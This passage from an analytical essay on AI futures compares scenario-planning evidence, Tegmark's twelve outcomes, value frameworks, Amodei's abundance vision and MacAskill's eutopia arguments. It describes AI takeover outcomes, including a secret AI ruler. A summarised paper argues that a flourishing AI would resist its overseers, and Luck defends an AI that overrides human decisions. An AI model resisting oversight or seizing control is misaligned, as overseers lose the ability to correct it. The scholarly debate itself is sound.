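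Most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works. *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) found that it rarely gives robust evidence of how the recommended steps produce results. *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017) concluded that the research is useful to practitioners but not rigorous, partly because it relies on accounts by practitioners, who are often biased. Wack's account of scenario planning at Shell shows another limit of such evidence. His planners may well have helped the company, but we can't observe how Shell would have done without them.

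The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research on how scenarios work in practice. It found that even well-made scenarios can fail to affect policy if they contain irrelevant information, lack support from key people, or have no firm place in the organisation. It also noted a shortage of research on how scenarios influence policy. Influence is a low standard anyway, because a scenario may change a policy for the worse.

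Derbyshire and colleagues want more experiments. They count 23 distinct ways of creating scenarios, few of which anyone has tested. Some scholars resist experiments because the effect of a scenario exercise comes from its many steps, the people involved and the organisation around them, most of which a laboratory removes. Derbyshire and colleagues accept this complexity but see no reason not to test parts of the process separately. They recommend conceptual replication, which means testing the same idea with different people and methods instead of repeating one procedure exactly. If imagining a crisis made students, civil servants and engineers all consider more options, the effect would be hard to dismiss as a product of the laboratory.

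Meanwhile, scenarios are becoming more popular in research on AI. Barnett and colleagues found 59 computing papers from the past decade that used them to explore new technologies. From 2015 to 2020 there were about two a year, but there were 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 papers, all but one of them from 2022 or later. Researchers used scenarios for five purposes:

- finding out what people need and value;
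- helping marginalised groups imagine technologies of their own;
- provoking reflection about ethics;
- anticipating threats;
- exploring how people might react to a technology before its launch.

Most of these purposes don't require accurate predictions. A story about an AI system on a hospital ward is useful if a nurse reads it and points out a problem the designers had missed. Anticipating threats is different, because someone eventually has to check whether the threats were real and whether the warnings led to useful action, and the method's popularity isn't evidence about either.

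### Forecasts that change what happens

Predictions can come true, or fail to, because people act on them. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry planned around that rate, and every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't match it. Gordon Moore himself called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of rapid AI progress may work similarly, because they attract money and talent.

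A scenario about an arms race could also be self-fulfilling. If American officials read that China is bound to race, they may speed up, and Chinese officials will then have good reason to do the same. A scenario about a disaster may instead be self-defeating if it leads people to prevent the disaster, as its author usually hopes.

Sometimes no single published probability can be right. Suppose an AI disaster has a 30 percent chance if governments do nothing and a 10 percent chance if they act, and they will act only if forecasters put the risk at 20 percent or more. Any forecast of 20 percent or more then leads governments to act, which lowers the real chance to 10 percent, while any lower forecast leaves it at 30 percent. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing both figures with their conditions, which is one more argument for the conditional forecasts that Sarma's team recommends.

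Self-defeating scenarios are hard to judge. If governments slow AI down after reading *AI 2027* and no disaster follows, its supporters will say the warning worked, while critics will say there was never any danger. Scenario authors can make this dispute easier to settle by listing in advance the decisions that would prevent the outcome. If nobody makes any of those decisions and the outcome still doesn't occur, they can't credit the warning.

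### Preparing people instead of predicting

Many scenario planners would judge scenarios by how well they prepare people, not by their accuracy. Wack took this view, and Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts for preparation too. They add that planning for difficult futures often produces tools that also work in easier ones. For example, a government that has prepared for AI agents spreading through its networks can probably cope better with ordinary hackers.

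This is a reasonable defence, but planners still need probabilities. A government can't prepare for everything, so it has to decide how much to spend on each danger. If a vivid story makes one danger seem three times as likely as it is, that danger will probably get too much of the money. The conjunction fallacy is then just as harmful as in a forecast.

The defence also needs evidence that scenarios prepare people, and do so better than cheaper methods. A government could test this with 40 teams of officials. Half, chosen at random, would spend two days on AI scenarios. The rest would spend two days reading the same facts and learning to estimate probabilities. Six months later, every team would face a simulated crisis. Judges who did not know which training a team had received would score how soon it noticed the problem and how good its options were.

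The crisis would have to be one that none of the scenarios described. A team that has rehearsed a cyberattack will do better in a cyberattack, but scenarios are defended as preparation for more than the events rehearsed, since planners admit that the real future will differ from all their stories. Some teams should also get a situation that looks alarming but turns out to be harmless. If the teams that used scenarios overreact, their training has made them jumpy rather than prepared.

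Researchers would learn little from such a test about mistakes that last for centuries, since nobody can wait to see the results. But they could test whether the teams can recognize decisions that are hard to undo, a skill that would help to avoid such mistakes. They could give the teams descriptions of old decisions, with the names and dates removed, and ask which ones later governments easily reversed and which ones nobody managed to undo. If working through long-run scenarios is good preparation, the teams that have done it should answer more accurately.

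## Classifying and ranking long-run outcomes

Officials who want to avoid a lasting mistake need some idea of which end states would count as one. Nearly everyone would include extinction. But people disagree about a world in which an AI makes every important decision and everyone is happy. Some doubt that the AI would stay kind, while others would object even if it did, because they care about more than happiness.

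### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

Max Tegmark, a physicist and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, described twelve outcomes in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a sentence or two. These summaries don't always specify who is in charge, so a few entries in the control column below are inferences. "Uploads" are people whose minds run on computers.

| Outcome | Who holds control | How humans fare |
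|---|---|---|
| Libertarian Utopia | Nobody in particular; property rights keep the peace | Live peacefully alongside cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences |
| Benevolent Dictator | An AI, openly | Live under strict rules that most of them welcome |
| Egalitarian Utopia | Nobody in particular; there is no property | Live peacefully with cyborgs and uploads on a guaranteed income |
| Gatekeeper | Humans, except that an AI blocks any other superintelligence | Have robot helpers, but technology never advances further |
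| Protector God | An AI, in secret | Are happy and feel in charge; many doubt that the AI exists |
| Enslaved God | The humans who confine the AI | Well or badly, depending on those humans |
| Conquerors | An AI | Die, by a method they don't understand |
| Descendants | AIs, once humans have gone | Die out gracefully, proud of their successors |
| Zookeeper | An AI | A few survive, as unhappy captives |
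| 1984 | A human surveillance state | Live under surveillance, with some AI research banned |
| Reversion | Humans | Live without modern technology, rather like the Amish |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | Die out through war, engineered disease or the like |

How people fare does not depend only on who is in control. AI is in control in five of the twelve outcomes, and those five range from human happiness to extermination. The Enslaved God outcome alone covers nearly as wide a range, since the people who confine the AI might use it to cure every disease or to enslave everyone else.

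Other groupings of the twelve scenarios hide other differences between them. The consultancy Innovation Vista sorts them by whether superintelligence coexists with humans, never arrives, or replaces them. This puts Zookeeper in the same group as Protector God, although humans are miserable in the first and content in the second.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, Tegmark says he tried to make every scenario sound as positive as possible and still had misgivings about all of them. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) asked readers which of the twelve scenarios they would prefer, who should be in control and what a civilisation should strive for. By the time he published the results, 14,866 people had taken it. It makes sense to separate these questions because someone may like Protector God for its happiness but reject it for its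 secret ruler.

### Baum's trajectories and Dator's images

Tegmark's outcomes are mostly end states. Seth Baum and colleagues instead classified trajectories, in a 2019 paper called "Long-term trajectories of human civilization". The podcast interview *Baum on the Long-Term Future of Human Civilisation* goes through their four types:

- **Status quo.** Civilisation stays much as it is.
- **Catastrophe.** Civilisation collapses, and may or may not recover.
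- **Technological transformation.** New technology changes civilisation radically.
- **Astronomical.** Civilisation spreads through the solar system and beyond.

This scheme covers the scale of the future and the possibility of recovery after a disaster, which are hard to see in a list of end states. The types can also follow one another. For example, a society might collapse, recover, and settle other planets a thousand years later. But the scheme leaves out who governs and how they treat people. A dictatorship that spread to other stars and a federation of free planets would both be on an astronomical trajectory.

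Jim Dator, a futurist at the University of Hawaii, classified what people expect or hope for. He collected images of the future from official plans, laws, politicians' statements, science fiction, opinion polls and his own students. Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, reports that nearly all of them fell into four groups:

- **Continued growth.** The economy keeps expanding, as almost every government officially expects.
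- **Collapse.** Society falls to a lower level of development or dies out.
- **Discipline.** People give up endless growth and organise life around survival, fair distribution, or a religious or cultural creed.
- **Transformation.** Technologies such as AI and genetic engineering turn humanity into something "posthuman".

Dator insists that none of these four futures is a best or worst case. In his workshops, each group has to imagine living in one of them, with the instruction "Love it, because you can't leave it." Groups usually find a way to cope, which he takes as evidence that there is no worst case. He adds that some people would welcome a simpler life after a collapse. This is a useful correction for planners who assume a poorer society must be miserable. The argument fails for extinction, which Dator puts in the same category as collapse, because nobody would be left to cope.

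His claim that all four are equally likely in the long run is also doubtful. In one exercise he split continued growth into two, making five futures. If those five were equally likely, the chance of growth would rise from 25 to 40 percent, although nothing about the world had changed.

Dator later argued in *Four images of the future* that any account of the future must include energy, the economy, the environment and government. These are good prompts for a writer, but none of them measures how well people live. His workshops also usually cover only the next 20 to 50 years, so the four images don't distinguish a temporary condition from a lasting one.

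### Seven dimensions of value

People who compare long-run outcomes usually care about some or all of the following:

- **Survival:** whether humans, or successors they would accept as their own, still exist.
- **Welfare:** how well people's lives go for them. Philosophers disagree about whether this consists of pleasure, satisfied desires, or things such as friendship and achievement that are good for people in themselves.
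- **Freedom:** whether individuals can live as they choose and, on a stricter view, whether anyone has the unchecked power to stop them.
- **Distribution:** how society divides wealth, power and opportunity.
- **Human control:** whether people together can still change the course of their society. Losing this ability is disempowerment.
- **Treatment of other minds:** how animals fare, and AI systems too if they can feel anything.
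- **Duration:** how long the condition lasts.

Individual freedom is easy to confuse with human control of the world. In Tegmark's "1984" scenario, humans run the world but most individuals have very little freedom. Under a tolerant AI ruler, individuals might be free to do almost anything they liked, even though humanity as a whole decided nothing.

An outcome's duration matters only because it multiplies the good or harm done each year. Suppose a harsh tyranny does 10 units of harm a year for 10 years, and a mild one does 1 unit a year for 10,000 years. The harsh tyranny does 100 units in total and the mild one does 10,000. These totals count harm in the distant future as much as harm now, which is an ethical assumption that not everyone shares.

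The treatment of other minds can also reverse a ranking. Suppose eight billion people each have a life worth 10 units, and a trillion AI systems, each with a life worth −0.1, make this possible. The people's total is 80 billion units and the AI systems' total is −100 billion, so this apparent utopia has a sum of −20 billion. Nobody knows whether the AI systems would feel anything. If they feel nothing, their total is zero and the sum is 80 billion.

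*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes a conflict between AI wellbeing and human control. The paper starts from the neo-Aristotelian view that intelligent beings flourish only by pursuing complex projects of their own, with enough dignity and confidence to resist arbitrary interference. An AI that flourished in this sense would sometimes resist its overseers. Training it to comply would keep people in control but harm its wellbeing, and would also make it easier for someone to push it into unsafe behaviour. The conflict is smaller if AI wellbeing consists of pleasure, because a contented AI might also be obedient.

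### A kind ruler whom nobody can remove

Suppose a superintelligent AI governs the world, cures diseases, prevents wars, and rarely interferes in anyone's life. Someone who judges outcomes by welfare would rank this near the top. So would many people who think freedom simply means not being stopped from doing what you want.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, would rank rule by a friendly superintelligence near the bottom. He uses Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to respect what the other sees as its own interests. A master who never gives an order still dominates a slave. Governments have power over citizens too, but in a good republic citizens can contest what the government does and, as a last resort, overthrow it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence that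 could outwit every attempt. Even a kind one would therefore dominate them, because they would be free only for as long as it allowed.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning applies to God, who also has power nobody can check. Anyone who wants God to exist must therefore reject part of Sparrow's argument. Luck rejects the premise that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a future in which AI makes humanity rich and decadent, and humans decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. If the AI cannot act against human interests, humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. If it can, it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second outcome is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity. He prefers "optimal" freedom, which is the most freedom people can have while a good ruler can still prevent atrocities.

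Luck's story is a good reason to think that other values can outweigh freedom. But he stipulates that his AI is right, and people deciding whether to give an AI permanent power would have no such guarantee. Luck accepts this, and is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. Sparrow shows that people would lose an important kind of freedom, but he calls the result disastrous without weighing that loss against benefits such as the end of disease.

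This dispute affects how people report their forecasts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) arranges outcomes in a decision tree with three questions: whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over, and whether its goals fit humanity's long-run flourishing. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of arriving, a 50 percent chance of taking over if it arrives, and a 40 percent chance of having the wrong goals if it takes over. A misaligned takeover then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 16 percent, and a benevolent one has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24 percent. Someone who agrees with Sparrow would count both as disasters and report a 40 percent chance of disaster, while someone who cares only about welfare might report 16 percent.

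Published estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI ends in disaster, mix different questions. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an interactive set of charts, identifies at least four, including whether AI will kill everyone and whether humans will lose control of it.

### Contented captives and unequal citizens

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. In 2015 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, sounded quite happy with the idea. Tegmark's zoo scenario is easy to judge because its captives are miserable. It would be harder to judge if the keeper gave people good food, company and entertainment, and they never wanted to leave.

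If welfare is pleasure, this outcome is excellent for the people in it. On the neo-Aristotelian view it is poor, since they have no serious projects of their own. People who think welfare consists of satisfied desires could judge it good or bad. The captives have what they want, but perhaps only because the keeper raised them to want it. Many philosophers would therefore count only the desires people would keep if they understood where those desires came from.

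*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI may override people's stated wishes for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing. In the zoo scenario, the AI keeper decides both questions. People who think humans must make these choices for themselves would rank the zoo low even if the keeper decided well.

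A free world with great inequality divides people differently. One of Dator's growth scenarios has excellent infrastructure, more well-off people than ever, and a huge underclass with little or no work. If the poorest people in it still have enough to live on, can vote, and need not fear anyone, they could be as free as the rich by Pettit's standard. A libertarian would also approve if the rich had acquired their property fairly.

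How people rank distributions of welfare depends on what they think matters. Suppose that in one society nine people in every ten have a welfare of 8 and the tenth has 2, for a total of 74 per ten people. In another society everyone has 7, for a total of 70. A utilitarian, who adds up welfare, prefers the first society. An egalitarian probably prefers the second, as does anyone who gives enough extra weight to the worst off. Someone who only wants everyone to have enough would have to decide whether 2 is enough.

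The assumption that the poor have no one to fear may be unrealistic. If a few people own the robots, the newspapers and the AI that advises ministers, they can probably turn their wealth into power over everyone else. The unequal society would then score badly on freedom too.

### Scoring four outcomes

The table below scores four invented outcomes from 0 to 10, counting only effects on humans. In "kind ruler", a benevolent AI has permanent control. In "free but unequal", society is rich but some people live in severe poverty. In "simple life", people have given up advanced technology and live in small farming communities. In "empty world", humanity has died out painlessly.

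| Outcome | Welfare | Freedom | Avoidance of suffering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind ruler | 9 | 1 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Free but unequal | 6 | 9 | 2 | 5.7 |
| Simple life | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Empty world | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 |

A different outcome ranks first on each measure. Kind ruler ranks first on welfare, free but unequal on freedom, and empty world on avoiding suffering, because nobody is left to suffer. A person can care most about suffering without wanting an empty world, perhaps because they also think that killing is wrong or that happy lives have value, but they would then be relying on more than one measure.

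Giving each column equal weight in the average is itself a judgment. If freedom counts double, free but unequal comes first with 6.5, and kind ruler falls to third with 4.75. Averaging also assumes that a high score in one column can make up for a low score in another. Someone who thinks that no amount of comfort makes up for a loss of freedom could multiply the scores instead, so that one very low score pulls the result down sharply. Simple life then comes first with 112, ahead of free but unequal with 108 and kind ruler with 72. With the same scores, all four outcomes have now come first under some rule.

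The scores involve further choices. Suffering lowers welfare, so averaging those two columns partly counts suffering twice. The "Empty world" outcome gets 0 for welfare, but average welfare is undefined when nobody exists. If 0 means the worst possible life, an empty world should perhaps score higher, because it contains no such lives.

### Why a single line misleads

A line from utopia to dystopia puts every outcome in a single order, so whoever draws it has already made these choices. Avin's request for more attention to the outcomes between the two extremes is sensible, but the kind ruler scenario is close to utopia for one reader and close to dystopia for another, so putting it in the middle would misrepresent both views.

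Globaia does better by plotting 34 AI futures on two axes, human control and human wellbeing. This separates a kind ruler (high wellbeing, low control) from a struggling democracy (the reverse). Most of the 34 involve humans giving up control, though this may only reflect which stories people like to write. The two axes still leave out how wellbeing is distributed, what happens to nonhuman minds, and how long the outcome lasts.

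People can agree on some comparisons without agreeing on weights. If one outcome is better on at least one measure and no worse on the others, it ranks higher under any rule that counts higher scores as better. None of the four invented outcomes is better than another in this way. If people could remove the kind ruler, though, and this raised that outcome's freedom score from 1 to 5 without lowering the other two, Sparrow would prefer the new version, and someone who cared only about welfare would have no reason to object. Luck might still object, because the humans in his story could have removed the AI before it stopped their attack. The aliens would then have died, and none of the three measures includes them.

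## The best outcomes

People who describe the best outcome of advanced AI often have different periods in mind. Some mean the first decade or so, when AI might cure diseases and make poor countries rich. Others mean the society that humanity eventually settles into, perhaps for millions of years, and hope for a eutopia, a future close to the best that people could feasibly reach. Still others mean the time in between, and hope for a world safe and open enough for people to work out what they want next.

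These visions can conflict. A government that wanted quick cures might let AI companies race, and the winner might then control everything that followed. One that cared only about the final society might hold AI back for decades, while people died of diseases that AI could have cured.

### Abundance within a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading AI company, describes the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone for weeks at a time. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

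Even millions of genius-level AIs would have to wait for cells to grow. They might also lack data, face systems too chaotic to predict, or be limited by laws, habits and physics. Extra intelligence helps little when something else is in short supply, just as an air force short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei therefore considers how much extra intelligence would help in each of several fields.

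Amodei is most confident about biology. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drive more than half of the field's progress and come about once a year. A few researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. Amodei concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times faster and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. He doubts that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to follow others.

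The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because it is only clear in hindsight which bacterial mechanism deserved attention. A virtual biologist in 1990 would have had thousands of mechanisms to choose from. Millions of copies could have investigated many of them at once, but they would have needed laboratories as well as computers.

Amodei expects this progress to prevent or cure nearly all infectious diseases, most cancers and most mental illnesses, and to double the human lifespan to about 150. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling would continue the trend. But he acknowledges that the earlier gain came largely from preventing premature deaths, mostly in childhood, and that the next one would require slowing ageing.

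He is less sure about the economy. His "dream scenario" has developing countries growing by 20 percent a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure was about $13,000 in 2024, so sub-Saharan Africa would need the full ten years, and longer if its population kept growing. He expects people in rich countries to work for a while at whatever AI does badly or expensively. Eventually, he thinks, AI will be so cheap and capable that the present economic system no longer makes sense, and he suspects a universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution.

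Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace or democracy, since it also improves surveillance and propaganda. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI, use it for military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. This plan is probably the most dangerous part of his vision, because rivals would see the coalition trying to make its lead last. In quite a few of the Intelligence Rising games, the losing side attacked a leader for that reason.

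The essay describes what could happen if everything goes right, and Amodei says he doesn't know whether such a world is realistic. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is about the dangers. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, considers the later essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. Amodei has said all along that he concentrates on risks because they are what could prevent the good future. His company sells the technology, however, and he himself says that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about its benefits.

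### Tools instead of agents

The abundance Amodei envisions relies on AI that acts on its own. The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (2025), which Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote after interviewing experts, describes two ways to gain many of the benefits with less risk.

In the Tool AI pathway, companies build powerful systems that people can control, often designed for a single field and with little ability to pursue their own goals. A tool might predict how a protein folds, while a biologist decides what to do with the prediction. Public funds own shares in data centres and robots and pay dividends to citizens, who have an income even if their wages fall.

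The other pathway is d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, which Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, popularised. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power, and to do so without central control. Towns would have solar panels and batteries that keep working when the national grid fails, and local farms to supplement the large ones. A reader of the Foresight Institute's launch announcement objected that batteries are far too expensive for storing several days of electricity and that growing food under artificial light is very inefficient. Inequality is another problem, because rich communities could afford much better backup systems than poor ones.

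Both pathways face competition. Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), a podcast, discusses the trade-off between safety and speed. A company that sells only tools will probably lose customers to one that sells agents. Companies were already selling agents by 2026, so the world would have to reverse course to follow the Tool AI pathway. The d/acc pathway is difficult because many technologies help both attackers and defenders, as freely available models do in GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario.

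### The case for a narrow target

Amodei thinks many attempts to imagine a good world describe roughly the same one, with health, freedom, democracy and plenty. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), philosophers at the research group Forethought, argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that such a world might still fall far short of the best. Their example is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and in peace, do almost anything they want, and cause hardly any suffering to animals or digital minds.

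To compare futures, they use gambles. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, meaning one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, has a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between those two. A "mostly-great" future is worth at least 0.5, and a eutopia at least 0.9. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A single moral flaw can destroy most of a society's value.
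2. A rich, free and contented society can easily have such a flaw.
3. There are many possible flaws, they are fairly independent, and their effects multiply.
4. Most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that they count only a narrow range of futures as mostly great.
5. Therefore, unless people deliberately aim for the best outcomes, few of the futures in which humanity survives will be mostly great.

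To support the first step, Moorhouse and MacAskill point to slavery and the subjugation of women, which many people of the time, including some victims, did not recognise as wrong. They think the suffering on today's farms may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. They add that religious conservatives, environmentalists and socialists all have reasons to see the present world as a moral catastrophe. This last point is weaker support than it seems, because these groups object to different things. It shows that a world acceptable to everyone is hard to reach, but not that any one person's target is narrow.

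Abundance wouldn't correct a society's moral mistakes, and the people making them might be perfectly content. For example, future societies could contain vast numbers of digital minds. If humans own them as they own software today, this may be slavery on an enormous scale. If digital minds can vote, they may soon outnumber human voters and take over the government, which anyone who thinks human values are especially important would consider a disaster. There may be no compromise that is acceptable on every reasonable moral view. Society could also misunderstand wellbeing and fill the world with blissful beings who have no friendships or knowledge, or it could ban something extremely valuable because it seems unnatural.

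### Does value multiply?

The third step greatly affects the result. Suppose the value of a future depends on ten factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds, and each reaches 80 percent of its best. The future is then worth about 11 percent of the best possible if value is the product of the factors (0.8 to the tenth power), but 80 percent if value is their average. If value is the product, every factor would have to reach about 93 percent for the future to be worth half as much as the best, and about 99 percent for it to be a eutopia.

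Moorhouse and MacAskill give a similar model in which a future's value is the product of several factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the best feasible future scores about 0.48, but the average future scores only 0.03. About 1.5 percent of futures reach at least half of the best score. If value were the average of the factors instead, about 69 percent would.

Some goods do seem to multiply. A person with money, friends and an interesting job can still have a miserable life because of chronic pain. But if value is a strict product, a zero on any factor makes the future worthless, and few people would accept this for every factor. A planet of happy, free but identical people seems much better than an empty one. Suppose a complete failure on one factor removed only half of a future's value. A factor at 80 percent would then remove a tenth, and ten such factors would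 leave 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent of the value.

The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the factors. Five factors at 80 percent multiply to 33 percent, and twenty multiply to about 1 percent. Splitting "happiness" into "pleasure" and "contentment" makes the future look worse although nothing in it has changed. The factors also may not be independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also be careful about how it settles other star systems. If good decisions tend to occur together, great futures are more common than the model implies.

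The 11 percent figure has another problem. Under the gambling definition, anyone who accepts that figure should give up the future that scores 80 percent on everything for a 12 percent chance of the best feasible future and an 88 percent chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that this kind of conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. They suggest that intuition is unreliable here because people tend to think one more improvement would make life nearly perfect, then get it and notice how much better life could be. This may explain why common-sense utopia looks close to ideal, but it is a less convincing answer to people who think it wrong to risk everyone's lives for something better when life is already very good.

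### Views on which value levels off

The fourth step concerns scale. On a linear view, twice as many flourishing lives are twice as good. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Linear views are therefore extremely demanding. They also imply that a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this implication can seem fanatical.

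If value instead levels off, great futures seem easy to reach. Suppose that *n* solar systems full of flourishing people are worth *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) of the maximum. One system then achieves 50 percent and nine achieve 90 percent, so the rest of the universe can add no more than the remaining 10 percent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that it depends on how the view treats bad things. Suppose a civilisation has a billion good solar systems and one full of suffering. If the view applies the formula to good and bad separately, the good is worth nearly 100 percent and the bad takes away 50, so one terrible system among a billion good ones halves the value of the future. If the view instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the formula, the total stays near 100 percent. But then a universe with a billion terrible systems and a billion and one good ones would be worth 50 percent, because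 the difference is one good system, and few people would call that universe mostly great.

A view on which value levels off for the universe as a whole, aliens included, doesn't help much either. If there are vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity's contribution covers a tiny piece of a smooth curve, and that piece is almost a straight line.

These problems are serious for anyone who wants one formula for every possible population, but less so for people who don't think such a formula exists. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only moral views that can compare any two futures and give each a number, and they recognise that some views can't do this. For example, "90 percent of the best" has no clear meaning for someone who thinks that a world of monasteries and a world of explorers are both wonderful and that neither is better.

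Averaging moral views gives little help to people who are unsure which one is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The cautious one has a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 percent chance each of eutopia and extinction. The bold one has a 70 percent chance of eutopia, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. The bold option is much worse than certain extinction under one way of putting different moral views on a common scale, but far better than the cautious option under another. They draw no strong conclusion from this, and neither calculation alone is a sound basis for policy.

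### What a narrow target would mean

People can hit narrow targets when they aim for them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. People could similarly reach a very good future if enough of them came to share the right values, or if groups with different values traded with one another.

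In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80 percent, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10 percent of what it could. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10, the expected value of the future would be 8 percent of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 percent, while doubling the value of the futures in which people survive would raise it to 16 percent. This comparison doesn't show which would be easier. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he thinks the strongest argument against his approach is that people may not be able to improve the long-run future in this way.

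A low percentage also doesn't mean life would be bad. According to a comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could be vastly better than today's world, with real joy and freedom. If humanity is likely to miss the best future anyway, securing a common-sense utopia may be a more sensible aim.

### Purpose when nothing needs doing

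Even people who reach a very good future may wonder what to do all day. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a "solved world", in which technology can do everything people now do for practical reasons. People who lose only their jobs to machines can still exercise, cook and bring up children. But in a solved world, a pill might make people as fit as a year of training would, and a robot might look after children better than their parents, so many activities outside work would lose part of their point too.

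Bernard Suits had considered a similar world in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they agree to use clubs because they want the activity the rules make possible. In Suits's utopia, people have everything they need as soon as they want it. Someone who enjoys building houses can still build one, but only as a game, since a finished house is always available. A scientist can work on a problem the way someone does a crossword without looking up the answers. Suits concluded that games would fill such a life and be worth living for.

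Amodei is relaxed about this. He enjoys video games and cycling up mountains even though other people are much better at them, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. His argument is persuasive for hobbies, but less so for work in which people value being needed. A nurse who finds meaning in keeping patients alive would not get the same thing from a hospital game in which a machine would save everyone if needed. Suits raises this difficulty at the end of his book, where the Grasshopper imagines people discovering that they have only been playing games and deciding that their lives are worthless.

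Bostrom thinks that, besides games, people in a solved world could still have great pleasure, rich experiences, activities they do for their own sake, purposes they set themselves, and ties to other people and traditions. These ties are perhaps his best answer to the nurse. If a friend wants you in particular to speak at her wedding, a machine can't take your place, even with a better speech. Technology in Bostrom's world could also remove boredom directly by altering people's brains. Someone who thinks wellbeing is pleasure would see little wrong with that, but someone who values achievement for its own sake would say it hides the problem.

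### A good place to choose from

Few of these disagreements are likely to end soon, so some philosophers want to postpone the final choice. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), divides humanity's future into three stages. Humanity first reaches "existential security", in which the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It then spends as long as it needs, possibly centuries, on a "long reflection" about which future would be best. Only after that does it set about achieving its potential. Most people could live ordinary lives in the meantime, provided that nobody took a drastic and irreversible step before the discussion had got far enough.

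Humanity could wait for centuries and lose very little of the universe it could reach. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, but Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year, or 0.0002 percent after 10,000 years. People alive today would lose much more if waiting also meant doing without cures. A long reflection therefore makes more sense if people first pursue the medical advances in Amodei's vision of abundance and postpone only choices such as who owns other galaxies.

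*Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* defines MacAskill's term "viatopia" as a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. A viatopia doesn't require anyone to know what that future is, but it would presumably need low risks of catastrophe, power spread among many groups, and enough freedom for unpopular ideas to survive. A long reflection would be one form, but a viatopia could also be a busy, changing society that avoids permanent commitments.

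Tool AI may be more attractive as a viatopia than as a final state. Nearly all the experts interviewed for that pathway preferred it, at least for the near term. But a reader of the launch announcement had found that only one of 39 people in a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum favoured banning AI agents. The Foresight Institute replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that would let people develop AGI later and prepare for it better. The two results may be compatible, since the reader thought the survey question implied a permanent ban.

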